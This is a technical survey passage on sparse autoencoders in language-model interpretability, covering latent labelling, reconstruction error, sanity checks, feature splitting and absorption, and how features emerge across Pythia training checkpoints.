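Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead latents, which never activate. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the 34 million latents were dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% by starting each encoder direction equal to its decoder direction and adding a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones failed to reconstruct.

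### How a latent gets its label

A trained SAE comes with no names for its latents. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts share. Dictionaries are too large for people to do this by hand, so Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

1. They recorded the latent's strength on every token of 50,000 short text fragments and rescaled it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
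2. They showed GPT-4 five of the fragments with the highest strengths and asked what the latent responds to.
3. They gave that explanation to GPT-3.5, which had to predict the strengths on ten other fragments, half with high strengths and half chosen at random.
4. The correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths was the latent's score.

Scores varied widely, as the first five latents of one dictionary show. The explanation "the letter W and words beginning with it" scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court cases" scored 0.19. An explanation about actions that a subject or object performs scored −0.11, so it was no help. On average, latents scored higher than single coordinates of the stream, random directions and the directions that standard statistical methods find. That advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

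Labels based only on the examples that activate a latent or neuron most strongly can mislead. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged this way, so they sampled evenly across the full range of activation strengths. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is only 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% at activation strengths above 5.

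Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature may activate weakly because the model is less certain that the concept is present, or because the text concerns a related idea. Weak activations could also come from interference, or from the SAE having learned a slightly wrong direction. Strong activations matter more because they change the residual stream more.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each unit on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the words the unit made more likely. He considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. This is the best evidence from the early studies that latents are easier to understand than neurons,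 though it comes from one person and one very small model.

A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score under the simulation method because few of the test fragments contain "stop" in any other phrase. The problem is worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test, in which a language model is given the label and a shuffled list of texts and must pick out those that activate the latent. Latents that were active less often scored slightly better.

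These tests mostly check whether the concept is present when the latent is active. It's harder to check whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. For example, the Arabic-script latent often isn't active on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different latent is active instead. So "responds to Arabic script" accurately describes what activates the latent, but a researcher who used that latent alone to detect Arabic would miss some of it.

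### From a one-layer model to GPT-4 and open collections

The early studies used small models, and it wasn't clear whether the method would work on large ones. By mid-2024, researchers had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Since then, developers have released SAEs for every layer of some open models. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models, including mixture-of-experts models.

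| Study | Model | Source of the activations | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072; 4,096 in the main run |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | mainly the residual stream | half to eight times the stream's width |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
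| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | attention, MLP and residual stream, every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen Team | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |

Only a tiny share of these latents is active on any one token. Each of the Claude dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, and the Qwen SAEs use exactly 50 or 100. For Gemma 3, the published targets are 10–20 for the sparsest SAEs and 60–150 for the densest, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

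For Claude 3 Sonnet, reconstructions from the latents accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A dictionary can be accurate without being good, as the list of twenty features for twenty images showed.

The share of variance that a reconstruction explains doesn't show whether the missing part matters to the model. Researchers test this by replacing the real activations with the reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. In layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the replacement raised perplexity from 25 to 40. This is a large loss, since perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

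Other studies compare the damage with that caused by setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributes to prediction, and their largest recovered 94.5%. The figure for GPT-4 was 98.2%, but even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure when the activations come from the residual stream, because setting them to zero destroys everything the model has computed up to that layer. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. This figure is more informative, and it means that an account of GPT-4 based on these latents would leave out much of what makes it better than a far smaller model.

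### From apostrophes to errors in code

Many latents respond mainly to a single token. Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly makes "s" less likely to come next. It isn't active on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't", which have separate latents. In one dictionary for the one-layer model, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Other latents respond to Hebrew, DNA sequences or base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

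Some of the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet are much more abstract. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested it on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and it had the highest average activation of any latent in each language. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

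Another latent seems to represent errors in code. It activated on a misspelled variable name in Python and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it covers a broad range of errors, though they suspect other latents cover other kinds.

A third latent is active on the names of functions that add numbers. If a function called "bar" only calls another function, the latent is active on "bar" when the other function adds and inactive when it multiplies. So the latent can't just be detecting a nearby plus sign, and the model must have computed what "bar" does, at least in this simple case.

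Latents can also help diagnose faults. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen Team ranked the latents by how strongly they activated on the faulty response and found a strongly active latent for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text.

These examples were chosen because they are clear. Gao and colleagues looked at random activations instead, and found that many GPT-4 latents didn't yet have a single meaning. Dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained had latents for only about 60% of them.

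Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how often it appears. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so it had an even chance of including a concept that appeared about once in every 12 million tokens, or slightly less often. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A combination of other latents can still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, latents for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

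### What the reconstruction leaves out

Sparse autoencoders seem to miss more than rare concepts, which a large enough dictionary would eventually capture. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls predictably as dictionaries grow, but that a curve that levels off above zero fits the data much better than one that falls towards zero. They suggested that activations might contain some other kind of structure, or unstructured noise.

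In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear function of the activation $h$ could predict the error, $e=h-\hat h$, in 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for French. The error on French text then contains the whole contribution of the French direction, which a linear function can extract from $h$. So if a dictionary lacks some linear features, we would expect a linear function to predict its errors.

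About half of the error was predictable in this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. Linear functions predicted the size of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The rest of the error, the non-linear part, stayed roughly constant in size in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. Larger dictionaries reduced the error by shrinking the linearly predictable part. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, those trained on the non-linear part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents. Even so, the non-linear part damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size, just as the linear part did.

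One possible cause of the non-linear error is the simple encoder, which might choose the wrong latents or strengths from a good dictionary. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination. The search reduced the total error but barely changed the non-linear part, so the encoder probably explains little of it. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model reduced the non-linear error more. This suggests some of what looks like noise at one layer has structure that is easier to describe earlier in the model.

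The linear part of the error may be easier to recover. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesises that much of the error consists of linear features that the dictionary hasn't learned, and trains SAEs on text from a single domain. By contrast, Google DeepMind's team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given basic research on tools like SAEs a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues still list as open how much SAEs miss in practice and whether any of the error consists of truly non-linear features.

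## Controls and comparisons: whether extracted features belong to the model

An SAE produces a dictionary from any activations it receives, so sensible labels on its latents don't prove that the model uses the features they name. Researchers have therefore tested SAEs by applying them to untrained networks, repeating runs, changing settings and comparing the results with those of simpler methods.

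When an SAE fails such a test, it may have missed or distorted features that the model has, or the model may have no such features. The second explanation is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

### Untrained transformers

A transformer with random weights hasn't learned anything about text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. In one kind of copy, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A second kind did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and a third used the weights from before training began. They scored the labels of 100 latents from each SAE by giving a language model the label and texts with some tokens marked, and having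 it judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the randomised copies overlapped. Scores dropped to about the level of guessing only in a further control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

That control probably explains the result. In a network with random weights, "cat" still starts from the same embedding every time, so a latent can learn to respond to it and be accurately labeled "the word cat". Later layers needn't destroy this pattern. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x=Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has the same strengths $z$ but new directions. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that a random MLP can make its input look sparser. They don't know which effect matters more.

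In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while latents in the randomised copies tended to respond to only one or a few. The label scores did not reflect this difference, though they separated trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia models, as Bricken and colleagues had found with their one-layer model.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs capture what a model has learned, but they don't claim that SAEs fail to capture it. A latent that a random network couldn't plausibly have is better evidence than a high average score. One example is the latent in Claude 3 Sonnet for functions that add numbers.

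### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another the encoder directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, training could move each decoder direction, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length one, so identical directions score 1.)

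On Gemma 2 2B, soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. Their labels were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAEs, and they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. They did at least as well in an editing test that swaps latents between tokens, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

However, soft-frozen latents aren't really random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows a component of length 0.6 in another direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's stream, two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 0.02, so an overlap of 0.6 with a feature means that training has moved the latent a long way toward it.

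SAEs with completely fixed directions, a stricter control, did worse. With a random decoder or encoder, they explained only about 60% of the variance, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The exception was detecting a concept with a single latent, where accuracy was 70% with either a trained or a random decoder and 65% with a random encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

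They also ran SAEs on artificial data, with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. This is a hard case because the false reading for an absent feature is typically about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx 0.45$, compared with 0.14 in the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some features were far rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7% to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

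The experimenters put the features in this data themselves, so the results show that SAEs can miss most of the features that exist. An SAE's failure on a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Changing only the random seed

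An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a model has one true list of features and SAEs find it, the seed shouldn't affect which features they find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

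An algorithm then paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and 30% did in an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B.

Many of the other latents were interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more latents active at once reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not provide a universal list of the features a model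 uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is the average similarity of matched decoder directions, while the 42% figure is a share of latents, so the two results are compatible. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.55, the average would be 0.79, but 40% of latents would have no close counterpart.

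Researchers also disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs. But on GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between TopK ones, so small artificial tests like this may be a poor guide to real models.

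In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, under a looser criterion that compared only decoder directions. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

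Removing the unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their being active less often. The labels for unstable latents also describe surface details more often. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents.

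Unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. For example, if a group of activations varies evenly within a plane, north–south and east–west axes describe the plane completely, but so do the two diagonals. One run might learn latents along the first pair of axes and another along the diagonals, but both pairs would span the same plane.

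In such a case, the plane could be the model's real unit, and the choice of axes would be arbitrary. But when Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with known features packed into a few dimensions, SAEs again recovered the subspace but not the individual features. So there can be real individual features even where a group of latents is unstable.

### Changing the training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on activations from 5 million to 50 million tokens, and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens. But for one type of SAE, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched a latent in the reference, rising to 29% with 50 million. SAEs therefore need much less data to reconstruct activations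 well than to learn stable latents.

Ghosh and colleagues found that selecting activations to be as different from each other as possible gave higher label scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but worsened reconstruction.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the view that SAEs approach a real underlying list of features. The researchers trained SAEs on different collections of text, such as one from Wikipedia and one from other sources. Between 26% and 59% of the decoder directions in one SAE had a close counterpart in another. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median share with a close counterpart was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

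Some of the text collections overlapped, which may have raised the higher figures. Still, the range is similar to what Paulo and Belrose found when they changed only the seed, though they used different models and a stricter criterion. So training dictionaries on different text doesn't necessarily make them much less similar than changing the seed does.

Two latents with similar directions may also have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the image model DINOv2, recommends checking whether removing one latent of a matched pair changes the output in the same way as removing the other. The share of pairs that passed this check rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

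### Larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 text split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. If latents kept splitting as dictionaries grew, there would be no single correct dictionary size.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents, such as one for "make sure", reduced the reconstruction error because they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others duplicated existing latents, so adding them increased the error, and they reduced it only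 if they replaced the existing ones. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest.

To find out whether latents are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The second SAE split the direction for Albert Einstein into a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, German topics, words starting with a capital E, and a few others. When a language model was given the labels of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

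They concluded that no single dictionary size is likely to give a canonical set, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that latents in large ones can be divided, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

An overlap between "Einstein" and "scientist" also doesn't show that the model builds one from the other. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word counts, related words had overlapping directions even though each word was a separate feature by design. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

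Peng and colleagues assume that extracted features belong to the model, and derive predictions from that assumption. In their theory, every activation is a sparse sum of "atomic" features, and a dictionary too small to hold them all learns the most common ones. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save space with one word, "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree that stands alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better across varied situations.

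If this is right, many latents in a small dictionary should remain in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. The prediction could easily have failed, so this result supports the theory. But about 30% of the latents remain unaccounted for, and the test did not include models that generate text.

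### A latent for S-words that misses "short"

Splitting does little harm when the pieces are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with "L" and another for those starting with "l", and a researcher can use both. They also describe a more serious problem, absorption, in which a latent seems to track a general property but fails to activate on some cases because more specific latents activate instead.

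The sparsity penalty causes this. Let $u$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $u$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ is the direction for the word "short". On "short", both features are active, so the activation is $u+w$. If each direction has its own latent, both latents have strength 1, and the penalty is 2. But if the second latent has the direction $(u+w)/\sqrt2$, it can reconstruct the activation alone with strength $\sqrt2$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.

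The latent for S-words must then stay inactive on "short". It does so if its encoder direction is $u-w$, which gives 0 for "short" and 1 for other S-words. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, so training favours this arrangement.

Chanin and colleagues found such a case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent detects words that start with S fairly well, but on "short" it is inactive, and a latent for forms of the word "short" is active instead. The second latent's decoder direction overlaps only about a fifth as much with the S-word direction as the first's does, but it is active about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S-word direction to the residual stream. Removing the second latent greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short". Removing only the part of it that lay outside the S-word direction had no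 significant effect.

The model therefore represents and uses "starts with S" on the word "short", and a linear probe also detects it there. The exception exists only in the SAE's dictionary. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, so a latent's failure to fire is poor evidence that its concept is absent. This matters a great deal when using a latent to detect deception, for example.

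Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries would reduce absorption. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, and doubt that adjusting width or sparsity can solve the problem. Peng and colleagues predict that general latents will eventually return as dictionaries grow. In one of their embedding models, a dictionary of 512 latents had one that caught at least 88% of words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the best latent for "a" still caught every "ah" word but only 24% to 39% of words with the other prefixes, which had their own latents.

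At still larger sizes, detection of "a" words improved again. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so the main cause may be too tight a limit on active latents. The cause is still uncertain for models that generate text.

### Latents against simpler tools

Researchers also judge SAEs by how useful they are. Ghosh and colleagues ran SAEBench, a standard set of tests. One test measures how well a single latent detects a given concept. In others, researchers remove or change a few latents and look for side effects. They check, for example, whether a classifier stops relying on a misleading cue but still does its job, or whether a model loses its knowledge of one subject but keeps the rest.

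On several of these tests, the amount of training data made little difference, and sometimes the SAE trained on the least data did best. Two SAEs can therefore get similar scores while sharing almost no latents, so a good score doesn't show that particular latents are the model's own units.

SAEs have also done poorly against linear probes. No SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested matched a probe at identifying first letters. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) among studies in which SAEs generalised poorly across tasks. The comparison with probes isn't quite even, because a probe learns from labelled examples and an SAE has none. It counts against the directions the SAE learns, but not against features themselves. A linear probe succeeds only when the information can be read from the activations along a single direction, which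 is what the linear representation hypothesis leads us to expect.

Such results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the main developers of SAEs, to turn to other work after spending much of 2024 on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why. The team had measured progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructed activations, but couldn't say how useful an improvement in that measure was. It had also predicted that a classifier using a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, which proved mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from models with SAEs also went badly.

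Google DeepMind now recommends a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers pick a task that has a measurable result and bears on the safety of advanced AI, such as uncovering a goal that others have deliberately trained into a model. The researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probes, and develop new ones only if those fail.

The team still values SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. But it doesn't think they are useful enough to justify how much work the field has put into them. It also regards complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work. These are judgements about how to use research time, and a team could reach them whether or not models have well-defined features.

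### Neurons as a rival unit

Neurons are a baseline that needs no extra training, so they don't depend on the seed, data or size of a learned dictionary. If a neuron for S-words is inactive on "short", that reflects the model itself, since no added tool could have caused it. An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant, so there is no reconstruction error.

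The usual objection to using neurons as the units of analysis was that they are too hard to understand and that too many of them take part in any one behaviour. Arora and colleagues weakened the objection about numbers when they found a circuit of neurons for subject-verb agreement about as small as one made of SAE latents. A small circuit of latents is therefore no longer evidence that latents are closer than neurons to the model's own units.

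Latents seem easier to interpret, judging by the blind ratings of Bricken and colleagues. But the experiments on random networks show that a unit can be easy to label without reflecting anything the model has learned.

Single neurons are also imperfect units of analysis, because the model may use them only in groups, like the six that Shilov and colleagues found to act after "an". Attention heads and later layers receive the summed contributions of many neurons, so a list of neurons doesn't show which combinations those heads and layers respond to.

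## Training checkpoints: when features appear in language models

In the addition network, the general method formed over thousands of steps before test accuracy improved. Researchers look for similar patterns in language models by studying checkpoints from different points in training. Most use Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step updates the weights once, using about two million tokens.

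### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

If we train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, latent 17 in one is unrelated to latent 17 in the next. Matching each latent to the most similar one in the next SAE isn't reliable either, since even two SAEs trained on the same activations can share fewer than half their latents.

One shortcut is to train an SAE on the final model and apply it to all the earlier checkpoints. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) did this with 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. In between, the share fell by 32 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000 and then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps. These swings are hard to interpret because an SAE trained on the final model may miss a feature that an earlier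 checkpoint represents along a different direction. The concept would then seem to appear later than it did.

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, mainly to compare layers, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted them to training. The crosscoder receives the activations that every checkpoint $t$ produces for the same token. From these it computes one strength per latent, and then it rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with a separate decoder:

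$$f_i=\sigma\Big(\sum_t v_i^{(t)}\cdot h^{(t)}+b_i\Big),\qquad \hat h^{(t)}=c^{(t)}+\sum_i f_i\,\hat\varphi_i^{(t)}$$

In its simplest form, the loss adds up the SAE loss over the checkpoints:

$$L=\sum_t\Big(\|h^{(t)}-\hat h^{(t)}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|\hat\varphi_i^{(t)}\|\Big)$$

Suppose a latent has strength 1 on French text. The final model adds a vector of length 2 for French, and an early checkpoint adds nothing. The latent's decoder vector should then have a length of nearly 2 for the final model and 0 for the early checkpoint, since any other length for the early checkpoint would increase both the error and the penalty. Ge and colleagues therefore use the length $\|\hat\varphi_i^{(t)}\|$ to measure how strongly checkpoint $t$ represents feature $i$. To check this measure, they trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when a latent is active. The probes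 made smaller errors where the decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length.

Crosscoders can still split one feature into several latents. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three latents that all respond to long stretches of repeated text, each during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries had more of these splits. So the model may still have a feature after one of its latents disappears.

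*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a chain of SAEs, a method called SAE-Track. The first SAE starts from random weights, and each later one starts from the finished SAE for the previous checkpoint. Activations change only slightly between nearby checkpoints, so latent 17 tends to keep its meaning from one SAE to the next, and the later SAEs need less than a twentieth of the training steps. The method uses less memory and computation than a crosscoder, which needs more of both as the number of checkpoints grows. But a latent can still change its meaning along the chain, and it may be unclear whether the model or only the SAE has changed.

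A third method pairs latents from separately trained SAEs by what activates them. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) ran the SAEs on the same 20,000 tokens and matched two latents only if their activation strengths had a correlation of at least 0.5. This method can recognise a feature even if its direction has changed completely.

### Word statistics first, then features

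Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M, with 98,304 latents, and Pythia-6.9B, with 32,768. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, taking all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training.

Early in training, the models mostly learned how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. Their predictions quickly matched these frequencies in real text, and their loss approached the lowest value possible with this information alone. Few new features formed in this period. Some latents were active even at step 0, much like those in untrained transformers, and mostly responded to single tokens. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded.

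Most of the other features began to form around step 1,000. They reached full strength at very different speeds, and some appeared only late in training. Once formed, most lasted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present in 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. The features' total dimensionality, which measures how much of the layer's space they do not share, fell and then rose around step 1,000.

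The decoder directions also changed sharply around step 1,000, and for most features the directions before and after this point were nearly perpendicular. Afterwards they rotated slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after the change. A feature that hasn't formed yet has a decoder vector close to zero, whose direction may be little more than noise, so the perpendicular directions don't necessarily mean that existing features turned by 90 degrees.

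Ge and colleagues expected more complex features to form later. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites varied contexts. The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with when a feature peaked. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing, so it is a poor guide to when a given feature will appear.

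The order was clearer for three types of feature that the researchers identified with fixed rules in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which respond to the token just before the current one, appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features are active when a token occurs for a second time, and help predict that the token that followed it the first time will follow it again. They mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did context-sensitive features, which are active throughout particular kinds of text. Ge and colleagues describe the general order as previous-token, then induction, then context-sensitive, though the last two overlapped widely.

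### Meanings settle before directions do

Xu and colleagues examined two GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They distinguished features for a single token, such as "century", from features for a concept, such as a user authentication feature that is active on both "authentication" and "getRole()". Many token features existed from the start and kept their meaning. Other latents began as noise and gradually came to respond to a token or a concept, and some switched from one meaning to another.

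To measure how far a feature had formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens that activate it most strongly in the final model, and their surrounding texts. At each earlier checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity between the activations for these 25 tokens and subtracted the average for random tokens. Because the texts stay fixed, this measure doesn't depend on matching latents between checkpoints. Token features typically scored high from the beginning, as expected when all 25 examples contain the same word. Concept features started lower, and most of their scores rose smoothly and then levelled off.

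After a latent had acquired its final meaning, its decoder direction kept moving and stabilised only late in training. Researchers call this feature drift. A probe or steering vector made for one checkpoint may therefore fail on a later one, even if the model still has the same feature.

Stecher and colleagues found the same order with their own matching method. They followed about 50 long-lasting latents in each of two Pythia models. At step 1,000, the latents already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their decoder directions were barely more similar to the final ones than random directions. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final SAEs of Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.96, while removing the latents altogether raised it by 0.90, so the old directions were useless to the final model. Some of the mismatch may arise because separately trained SAEs can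 learn different directions for the same feature, but Xu and colleagues found drift without using separate SAEs.

Stecher and colleagues argue that these 50 or so latents form a "scaffold" for the rest. In Pythia-410M, removing them raised the loss by 0.52, while removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent latents raised it by 0.14. The difference was less certain in the smaller model, where the error ranges overlapped. They counted only latents active on at least 0.5% of tokens, which leaves out most specialised features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

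### When a feature starts to affect behaviour

A feature can exist for some time before it affects the model's output. To see when features become useful, Ge and colleagues tested Pythia-160M on sentence openings such as "The teachers near the desk", where the correct verb is "are" despite the singular noun just before it. They compared each opening $x$ with a version $\tilde x$ in which the subject had the other number, here "The teacher near the desk". The attribution of latent $i$ was approximately

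$$\big[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

where $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. For example, if a latent has strength 3 for "teachers" and 0 for "teacher", and each unit of strength adds 0.4 to the difference, its attribution is 1.2.

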